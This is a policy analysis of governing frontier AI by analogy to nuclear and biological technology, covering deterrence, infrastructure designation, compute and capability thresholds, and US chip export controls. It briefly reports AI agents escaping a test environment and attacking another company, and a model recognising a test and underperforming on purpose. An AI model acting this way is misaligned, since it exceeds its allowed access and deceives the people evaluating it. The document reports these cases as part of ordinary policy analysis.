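Governments list AI next to nuclear energy, but most people who publicly make the comparison are thinking of weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, argue that comparing AI to electricity or the printing press fails to convey the danger. They compare it instead to nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which can add to a nation's power but also cause mass destruction. From this comparison they derive a strategy of deterring rival states, keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists, and strengthening the domestic economy and military.

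*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that gained a monopoly on vastly superior AI could dominate the others, and one that lost control of such a system could endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore try to stop the project before either happened. They would spy on it, interfere with its training runs, attack its cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. Each state would hold back because it would expect its rivals to respond this way.

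The argument has weaknesses that nuclear deterrence does not share. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a state would have to judge from outside whether a training run had become intolerable, and the same building might be used to train a commercial product. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to help states make this judgement. They also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, yet one attraction of their covert methods is that the victim may mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault, in which case it would not deter the next project. A laboratory that keeps copies of its weights elsewhere can also resume once it finds new chips.

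Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor set out an opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, rather than to a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They return to the nuclear comparison in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay in their newsletter, which is also called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that nuclear non-proliferation was enormously costly but more or less enforceable because it depended on controlling enriched uranium. They say AI has no equivalent material, its core techniques are well known, and adversaries can match a frontier model within months. A government that insisted on non-proliferation would have to restrict open-weight models, then ordinary paid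 access, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

The copying example supports their view on weights, but only partly supports their view on chips. They regard export controls on chips as a modest measure that does little to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available. That can be true even if the controls slow a rival's training programme, which is a separate aim. Their estimate of a few months does not justify doing nothing, because defenders can use the time. They accept this when they write favourably of testing models before release.

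They are less convincing when they say that the nuclear regime, once built, did not need rebuilding every few years. Exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 nuclear test, and the IAEA adopted stronger inspection powers in 1997, after Iraq hid a weapons programme from it. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian summary of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, goes further and questions whether nuclear governance has been as successful as people who treat it as a model assume.

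Officials may find Narayanan and Kapoor's three signs of an "extraordinary" intervention most useful. Such an intervention acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. Civilian nuclear licensing shows only the first sign. It is precautionary, but it binds the operators whose own plants might fail, and Congress created it by ordinary legislation. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, cites nuclear energy, along with railways and medicines, as evidence that American democracy can regulate powerful technologies and does not need to let AI companies police themselves.

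Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, tests the comparison with nuclear weapons by asking who makes the decisions. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of a frontier laboratory can decide to release a model that later harms millions. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while company heads answer to investors. Gibbons concludes that AI needs institutional checks on deployment. The comparison overstates how final a release is, because a company can withdraw a hosted model after the first signs of harm, although it cannot withdraw published weights.

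Gibbons also points out that the US military tries to keep its nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", whereas AI companies earn money by spreading their models widely. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task. Rules for guarding warheads cover thieves and unauthorised users, but not a weapon that leaves by itself. Putting AI models under full nuclear custody would also end the companies' commercial business, so anyone who calls a frontier model a weapon should say whether they want that.

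The "Manhattan Project" label, which Gibbons considers under-examined, has had official backing. A congressional advisory commission recommended such a programme for advanced AI in 2024, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. The label obscures the fact that the Manhattan Project was a state programme while AI is a private industry, which Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the most important difference between them. Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the Arabic version of a *Financial Times* column, writes that technology companies first paid for AI from their own cash and now rely on Wall Street. The nuclear arms race also involved private interests. Tooze cites an estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on it between 1940 and 1996, much of which went to contractors who worked to keep Washington alarmed.

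Hendrycks and colleagues often draw on nuclear history, but they oppose an AI Manhattan Project because they expect China to respond with hostile countermeasures. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, opposes one on practical grounds in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (April 2026). He says that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier laboratories, and doubts that a government project could employ them. The original Manhattan Project did employ foreigners, including Enrico Fermi and a team sent by Britain, but one member of that team, Klaus Fuchs, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. A government can therefore employ foreign researchers if it wants to, but its security officers would object because of the risk of espionage.

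Ball equally opposes a licensing agency like the one for medicines, because no single body could cover every risk of a general-purpose technology. This is a good objection to licensing AI in general, but a weaker one to licensing a few dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in critical software. He also rejects laissez-faire, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. He proposes that companies disclose their most serious risks, that a federal centre test models, and that private organisations verify the companies' safety claims.

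Nuclear power offers some support for private verification. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants. But the institute worked alongside a federal regulator that could shut a plant down, and Ball's inspectors would have no such regulator unless Congress created one.

### Is biotechnology the closer comparison?

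Biotechnology is a closer comparison for model weights than nuclear technology is. Weights can be copied, and a pathogen sample can be grown, so a laboratory cannot tell by counting its vials whether someone has taken a trace and grown more elsewhere. Much of the expertise in biotechnology is in the private sector or universities, and the same methods can be used to make medicines or weapons.

Biologists have also learned that information can replace the physical sample. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered by mail. The work cost about $100,000. Nobody could recall the virus's published genetic sequence, so the remaining place to stop such a project was the company that made the DNA. Hendrycks and colleagues base their AI safeguards on those of DNA suppliers, which can check orders for dangerous sequences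 and refuse them. An AI laboratory that runs its own model can likewise check requests for help with an attack.

Controlling access through suppliers works only while customers need them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without sending requests to its developer, just as someone with a benchtop DNA synthesiser can make DNA without ordering it. AI users also need advanced chips, a barrier that biology lacks, but they face fewer practical barriers after that. A would-be bioterrorist still has to grow, store and spread an organism, and can fail at each step, whereas an attacker who uses AI to break into computers can do all the work on a computer.

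The rules for biology also depend on knowing the hazard in advance. The American government can list dangerous pathogens because scientists have studied most of them for decades. AI developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Derek Thompson, the journalist Narayanan and Kapoor were replying to in their later essay, considers this the main reason to treat AI as abnormal. A government that modeled its AI rules on those for biology would therefore have to list dangerous capabilities instead of particular models.

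## Choosing the legal category and the models it covers

The White House's technology list guides research funding but places no duties on companies. To make frontier laboratories report, test or ask permission, officials also have to put frontier AI in another legal category and say which models that category covers.

### Four legal categories

The US government has used each of these categories for nuclear energy or biotechnology.

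| Category | What it triggers | Nuclear or biotechnology example | Frontier AI in the US, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority list | Research funding and coordination between agencies | Biotechnology on the White House list | Listed |
| Critical infrastructure sector | A lead agency, joint planning and shared warnings, mostly voluntary | Nuclear reactors, materials and waste | Not a sector |
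| Controlled item | A licence before certain exports | Dangerous pathogens, some fermenters | Advanced chips, but not model weights since the government withdrew a 2025 rule |
| Licensed activity | No operation without permission, plus inspections | Nuclear power plants | No licence |

A technology can be in several categories at once. The owner of a nuclear power plant shares threat information with the rest of the nuclear sector, holds an operating licence, and needs authorisation before sharing reactor know-how with many foreign partners. Each category deals with a different problem. An export licence can keep a machine from a rival, but it doesn't help a hospital whose supplier fails. A sector plan may help the hospital, but it doesn't stop anyone from selling a dangerous product.

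A licence is the strictest of the four because the activity is illegal without it. Commercial power reactors need one, and the regulator also stations its own inspectors at the plants and can order a shutdown. The rules on dangerous pathogens are lighter because a registered laboratory needs no separate approval for most experiments.

No American law requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. The closest thing is a Senate draft. Citing Reuters, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A power to block is weaker than a licence requirement because a release goes ahead unless officials act in time.

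Anthropic has drafted a federal bill with a narrower power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The firm notes that no disclosed incident has caused harm on this scale. The department would therefore have to argue from forecasts, which a judge might find hard to weigh.

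California may go further. In November 2026, a panel convened by the governor recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel also wants the state to license the auditors who test AI models, and to revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise. The recommendations would take effect only if the legislature enacted them.

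### Should AI be a critical infrastructure sector?

The United States has 16 critical infrastructure sectors. After Congress ordered a review of them in 2021, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed four conditions for adding a new sector. The sector's assets must serve common functions for the economy, government or society. Disruption must be debilitating to security, the economy, public health or safety. Existing laws and institutions must fall short of managing the risks across the sector, and the sector must stand to benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

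*The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that AI meets these conditions and that the President must designate it. The proposed sector includes model developers, data centres, chip designers, chip factories, the services that deliver AI to customers, and power lines and communication cables built specifically for AI. Many of these businesses already belong to other sectors, such as information technology, communications or energy.

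Some of the evidence that disrupting AI would be debilitating shows only that people use it. The group cites surveys in which 64% of federal employees used AI applications several times a week or daily, and 51% of professional programmers used AI tools every day. If the tools failed, many of these people would probably work more slowly but still do their jobs. The group also warns that losing 0.1% of data packets can stall a training run. A stalled run would cost the laboratory money, but customers could keep using its finished models.

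The evidence on shared failures is better. A handful of companies make the foundation models that other products run on, so one compromised model can affect every product that uses it. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped the code from running. In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. These cases make it plausible that an attack on AI suppliers could do national damage, although neither did so in the United States.

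Designation would give AI a lead federal agency. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, that agency would work with other agencies and companies on security standards, identify the most important AI companies, and include the sector in a national risk plan that the government renews every two years. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share what they could with industry. The group also wants the lead agency to coordinate funding and emergency powers to secure supply chains.

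AI companies would also come under a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Once CISA's final rule takes effect, the law will require certain companies in the existing sectors to report serious incidents to the agency within 72 hours. A large AI laboratory probably belongs to the information technology sector already, so this may add less than it appears to. The law deals with attacks on computer systems, so a laboratory that finds dangerous behaviour in its own tests might have nothing to report.

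CISA had proposed evaluating two earlier candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy (the industries based on biotechnology and biological resources), but President Biden added neither when he renewed the list in 2024. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not make sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. The group replies that no regulator has authority over AI to match its risks, and that other sectors have no equivalent of stolen model weights or poisoned training data. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about the bioeconomy, but a weaker answer to the one about space. The group itself argues that AI runs through banking, energy, defence and government, which sounds much like the officials' reason for refusing space.

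A new lead agency would also have limited power, since policy for critical infrastructure sectors relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. Whether or not AI is designated as such a sector, officials who want enforceable security standards for AI data centres would probably need Congress to act.

The government could instead add AI to an existing sector. In January 2017, after Russian interference in the presidential election, the Department of Homeland Security made election infrastructure a subsector of the government facilities sector. The change gave state and local election officials priority for federal help and added no federal regulation of how they ran elections. Making AI a subsector of information technology would avoid some of the arguments about boundaries.

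CISA's work has also moved from whole sectors towards specific companies and assets. The 2024 memorandum that renewed the sectors required the agency to keep a non-public list of "systemically important entities", whose failure could cause damage on a national scale. President Trump ordered a review of that memorandum in March 2025. Listing specific entities suits frontier AI better than designating a sector, because the government could include a few laboratories and cloud companies without deciding whether every chip designer and chatbot company belongs there too. It would also be less likely to produce another database with trivial entries such as petting zoos.

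In September 2024 the UK government designated a type of asset, data centres, as critical national infrastructure, the first addition to that category since 2015. It set up a team of officials to watch for threats and promised operators priority access to the security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre. The designation did not impose security standards, so in November 2025 the government introduced a bill to place binding cyber security duties on larger data centres.

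The British designation protects the buildings that house AI but gives the government no authority over the models inside. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says British AI regulation lacks, among other things, statutory access to models and a power to stop them.

In the United States, neither the President nor Congress had made AI a sector by the start of December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judge that it is still unclear what the party will do on AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* lists data centre regulation, safety standards, monitoring and research as possible priorities. President Trump could designate AI without Congress, but his administration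 has been shifting responsibility for infrastructure to the states.

### Drawing the line by training compute

Any binding rule must also specify which models it covers. Most AI legislation so far has used training compute as at least part of the test.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. The developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model does not present systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities justify it.

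American thresholds are ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump rescinded the order, but California adopted the same threshold in its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53. That law puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10²⁶.

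A developer can estimate the total before training starts. Suppose that it has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 35% of their top speed. A 90-day run lasts 7,776,000 seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is 27 times the European threshold and 2.7 times the American one. The model would cross the European threshold on the fourth day of training and the American one on the thirty-fourth. With 30,000 chips, the same run would take about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below California's. An inspector who counts the chips therefore also needs to know how long and how efficiently they ran.

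Compute thresholds can miss strong models. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. A month later the company released R1, a further-trained version of V3, and reported mathematics and programming results close to those of OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available. GPT-4, an older model that is weaker on such problems, would cross the European threshold, since the research group Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

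Better training methods make the problem worse each year. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months, a little less than a threefold reduction per year. If the reduction were threefold each year, a developer could match the model in the worked example with about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP one year later, below the American threshold. After three years, it would need about 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but the law would then cover many ordinary models as well.

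A developer can also train a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The compute used to train the stronger model does not count towards the smaller one's total. In April 2026 the White House science office warned of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million.

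Some gains come after training, when users let a model spend longer on each problem or connect it to other software. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* therefore holds that changes in tools, permissions and operating environments can advance the frontier. A regulator who looks only at training compute would miss these changes.

Several proposals add a second test to the compute threshold. *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, which four US senators put forward in 2024, required 10²⁶ operations and either broad general ability or an intended use in biological or chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) uses a lower compute threshold of 10²⁵ but adds a financial test. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*, the framework would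 cover only companies whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. This would exempt universities and start-ups, but also a small company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model. DeepSeek's R1 would have fallen below the compute threshold, regardless of DeepSeek's revenue.

### Drawing the line by capability

Governments can instead regulate models by what they can do. Most frontier laboratories already have policies of this kind. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It defines capability thresholds as the points at which particular abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards.

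A developer sets such a threshold by identifying a way the model could do harm, such as helping someone with little training to make a biological weapon, and deciding how much help would be too much. Developers often compare the model's help with what the person could achieve using textbooks and a search engine. The developer then tests the model for that ability and strengthens its safeguards if the model reaches or approaches the threshold. These may include tighter security for the weights, limits on who can use the model, or a decision not to release it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is one working example.

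*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which quantify the likelihood or severity of a bad outcome. Nuclear regulators use risk thresholds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has long aimed to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year of operation. Engineers can estimate that chance from decades of records on pumps, valves and power supplies. AI developers have no comparable record of how their models fail, which is a good reason to start with capability thresholds.

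A capability threshold would cover a model like R1 if it had a dangerous ability, however little compute its developer used. But a government can't apply the threshold until there is a model to test, and testers can miss abilities. Users may later find a better way to prompt the model, or the model may recognise the test and perform worse on purpose.

Some of the abilities that matter most also have no agreed evaluation methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, points to loss of control, cyber capability, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability. The framework would leave a federal centre to develop the methods later, together with the companies it measures. The institute warns that if Congress overrides state laws before the methods exist, the state rules will be gone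 before the federal ones work.

Companies have had trouble setting the thresholds too. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic wrote in a policy it has since revised that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons capabilities. It kept a list of specific abilities of concern but shared it only with selected organisations. The secrecy is understandable because the list could guide an attacker, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible. Executive Order 14409 has the same problem. Its cyber threshold is classified, and the White House had not published the associated voluntary testing framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

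*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that lawmakers draw on these private thresholds. Lawmakers who copy a company's threshold may also copy the guesses behind it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) looks for common thresholds for cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research, so that companies with similar models would have to meet similar standards.

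China classifies AI risk partly by how people use AI. The 2025 edition of its AI safety governance framework has five tiers of risk, and AI applications for designing pathogens belong in one of the top two, "major" or "especially major", according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). Officials can easily apply this approach to software sold for biology, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which may help with pathogen design even though nobody built it for that purpose.

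The most practical rule would combine compute and capability thresholds. Developers would have to test any model above the compute threshold, and the results would determine what safeguards it needs. The regulator would also need the power to call in models below that threshold, much as the European Commission can, so that it doesn't miss capable models trained with less compute, such as DeepSeek's R1.

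### The November 2026 proposal for hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government set the capability thresholds. The short document circulated in Washington in November with no named author or sponsoring organisation, so readers cannot judge who would gain from it or how much support it has in Congress.

Under the proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would create a common scale of AI hazard levels. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. Agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners with full access to facilities and models would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models and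 check that the safeguards match each model's level. Military AI would face stricter testing, and companies that knowingly conceal serious risks could face civil liability.

The scale has two models that work differently. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far an accident could spread. Under its 1992 standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 put a building in hazard category 3, where the main danger is to people nearby, and 900 grams put it in category 2, where an accident could affect the wider site. Category 1 is for facilities, such as large reactors, that could cause serious harm beyond the site. If a building holds several materials, officials divide each quantity by its threshold for a category, and the building falls in that category if the results add up to one or more.

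Biosafety levels depend much more on expert judgement. The four levels run from work with harmless microbes to work with viruses such as Ebola, for which researchers wear full-body suits or use sealed cabinets. Biologists consider how severe the disease is, how it spreads, whether a treatment exists and what the researchers plan to do. For instance, researchers can do routine work with blood samples that contain HIV at level 2, but work with concentrated virus calls for level 3. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health publish the levels as guidance, which becomes binding mainly through grant conditions and the separate rules on dangerous pathogens.

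AI is more like the biological case than the nuclear one, because there is no material to weigh. Training compute is the nearest equivalent to grams of plutonium, and it is a poor guide to danger. The hazard also depends on what people do with the model. The same model weights could need one level of protection while a laboratory runs the model behind its own safeguards, and a higher level if the laboratory plans to publish the weights.

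Anthropic had already modelled its AI safety levels loosely on biosafety levels, according to METR. The Future of Life Institute's *Governance Framework Figure* (2023) linked two of its proposed levels to 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP and proposed that national authorities approve a laboratory's safety plan in advance. Under the 2026 proposal, unlike Anthropic's system, government agencies would set the levels and examiners would check them. The proposal does not specify how to identify "the most advanced AI models", so officials would still need a compute threshold or some other way to decide which companies receive examiners.

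The six-month deadline looks optimistic. The National Institutes of Health took about sixteen months after the Asilomar meeting to publish its gene-splicing guidelines, even though biologists already had long experience of containing microbes. Agencies might meet the deadline with a first version covering cyberattacks, since testers can put a model on a practice network and see what it breaks into. A version covering loss of control would probably take longer, because testers would first have to agree on what to measure.

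## Setting export controls on chips, models and know-how

US law already treats advanced chips as a controlled item. For 22 months, a rule did the same for some model weights, but nobody enforced it. An official who treats frontier AI as a controlled item has to decide which parts of the technology need a licence, which countries the rule covers and who gets an exception. In its August 2026 strategy, the White House presents export controls as a way to protect leading capabilities and influence where technologies develop, but it also plans to cut controls that hold American companies back. Most of these decisions fall to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses dual-use exports.

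### What to control

Factories need special machines to make AI chips, developers need the chips to train and run models, and both need skilled people. A government can require a licence at any of these points.

| Target | What a licence can prevent | Main weakness | US position, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | A rival building its own chip industry | Other countries also make the equipment | Licence rules since October 2022 |
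| Chips | Large-scale training and use of models | Smuggling and resale | Licence for about 45 countries, and for Chinese-owned buyers anywhere |
| Remote computing | Renting chips abroad that a buyer cannot import | Sellers must know their customers' customers | Licence above a threshold since November 2026 |
| Model weights | Transfer of a finished model | Files are easy to copy, and published ones are exempt | No specific control |
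| Know-how | Teaching a rival's engineers | Hard to detect, and disruptive to research | Partial control |

Controls on chipmaking equipment take years to have an effect, but a country that can't make advanced chips has to keep buying or smuggling them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security said its 2023 revision of the 2022 rules aimed to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Japanese firms make other essential tools. The United States therefore had to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt their own controls, which they did in 2023.

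Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. US licensing requirements still apply because of the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with US technology. In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added two more foreign direct product rules and placed controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. According to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, these measures were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

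Know-how is harder to control because it travels with people. Showing controlled source code to a foreign colleague in the United States counts as a "deemed export" and needs the same licence as sending the code to the colleague's home country, which BIS defines as the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Permanent US residents are exempt, and so is published information. An engineer in California can therefore share a published paper on training methods with a Chinese colleague without a licence, but may need one to explain an unpublished chip design.

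In 2022, BIS exempted deemed exports from the main licence requirement for advanced chip technology, which spared American chip designers a large disruption. If Dean Ball is right about how many frontier researchers are foreign nationals, a strict deemed export rule for model weights could cause similar disruption by stopping many of them from working on their employers' models. The 2022 rules did require American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if they used no American goods.

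### How nuclear and biotechnology exports work

An American company can't ship a reactor or reactor fuel to a country until the two governments have an agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The buyer's government has to accept international inspections and guard the material. It also has to get American consent before it resells the goods, enriches the uranium or reprocesses the spent fuel. Congress can block the agreement, and each shipment still needs a licence.

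Nuclear know-how has its own rules, in Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations. A general authorisation covers most civilian work for a list of trusted countries. For other countries, including China, a company needs specific approval from the Secretary of Energy before it shares reactor technology, even with a foreign employee in the United States.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 member governments, makes it harder for buyers to avoid these conditions by going to another supplier. Members agree on lists of goods and conditions of sale, then apply them through their own laws. The group cannot enforce its guidelines, and it can make exceptions for political reasons. It was created in response to an Indian nuclear test, but in 2008 its members, at American urging, exempted India from the rule that a buyer must accept inspections at all its nuclear sites.

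Governments coordinate export controls on biotechnology through the Australia Group, which they formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Its members now include 42 countries and the European Union. They keep common lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment, such as fermenters that hold 20 litres or more and can contain dangerous microbes. Each government issues its own licences. Biotechnology has no equivalent of the section 123 agreements, and no international inspector checks what the buyer does with a fermenter after delivery.

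The United States sometimes acts before the group does. In January 2025 BIS imposed controls on certain machines that sort cells or identify proteins, partly because they can produce the detailed biological data that developers use to train AI models.

Section 123 agreements on nuclear cooperation work because the seller has something the buyer needs and can't easily get elsewhere. Nvidia's lead gives the United States some of the same leverage with AI chips. The Australia Group's lists of chemical and biological goods work if most sellers adopt them, but no comparable group of governments exists for AI chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers dual-use goods in general, but it decides by consensus and includes Russia, which can block new controls. BIS has therefore relied on its own rules and on separate deals with allies.

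### Which chips need a licence

BIS sorts chips by their total processing performance (TPP). To calculate it, a company multiplies the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is processing. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so speed alone would be a misleading measure. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

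989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. This is well above the threshold of 4,800 at which a data-centre chip needs a licence for restricted destinations. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also needs a licence if its performance density, the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a buyer could get around the limit by combining many small chips.

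The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worked out its chip controls by trial and error. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) recounts that the original rules of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and some manufacturing equipment. Those rules restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the H100's connections to other chips and sold the result in China as the H800. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for connection speed and added one for performance density.

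BIS had created a second category of controlled chips, covering those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, giving a density of 2.9. Its TPP was 32 points too low for the first pair of thresholds, and its density was 0.3 too low for the second.

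The H20 is a weak chip for training but a good one for running models. To produce each word, a chip has to read a large share of the model's weights from memory, and the H20 reads from its memory faster than the H100 does. The TPP formula does not include memory speed. In April 2025 the government closed this gap by requiring Nvidia to get a licence to export the H20.

### The diffusion rule and the H200 decision

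The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Biden administration's last major rule on AI exports, went beyond China. Companies in 18 allied countries could buy advanced chips with few limits, while China and other arms-embargoed countries remained largely cut off. Most of the world faced national quotas. The standard quota was 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 49,900 Nvidia H100 chips. Data-centre operators could get more by meeting security standards.

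The rule also created the first American export control on model weights. A developer would have needed a licence to export the closed weights of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for allied countries. BIS did not control published weights. It also excluded closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since anyone could already download a better one.

In May 2025, days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which chip companies and several foreign governments had objected to. BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026. In the meantime, companies were unsure whether parts of it that restated older guidance still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

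The administration also relaxed its policy on direct sales to China. In the summer of 2025 it agreed to license the H20, which it had stopped in April, and Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. The H200's TPP is more than six times the H20's.

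BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, just qualifies, but Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, does not. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the other conditions: a company's shipments to China could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen their own customers. The chips also faced a 25% tariff when they entered the United States on their way to China.

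The conditions on nuclear exports mainly protect against misuse after delivery. The conditions on H200 exports also protect American supply and raise revenue, but they don't provide for inspectors to check in Chinese data centres how the chips are used.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can use advanced chips without owning them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose among the world's top importers of AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China. Chinese firms could rent computing time in the new data centres there, apparently legally.

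BIS restricted this practice in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Subsidiaries of those companies count too. The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each.

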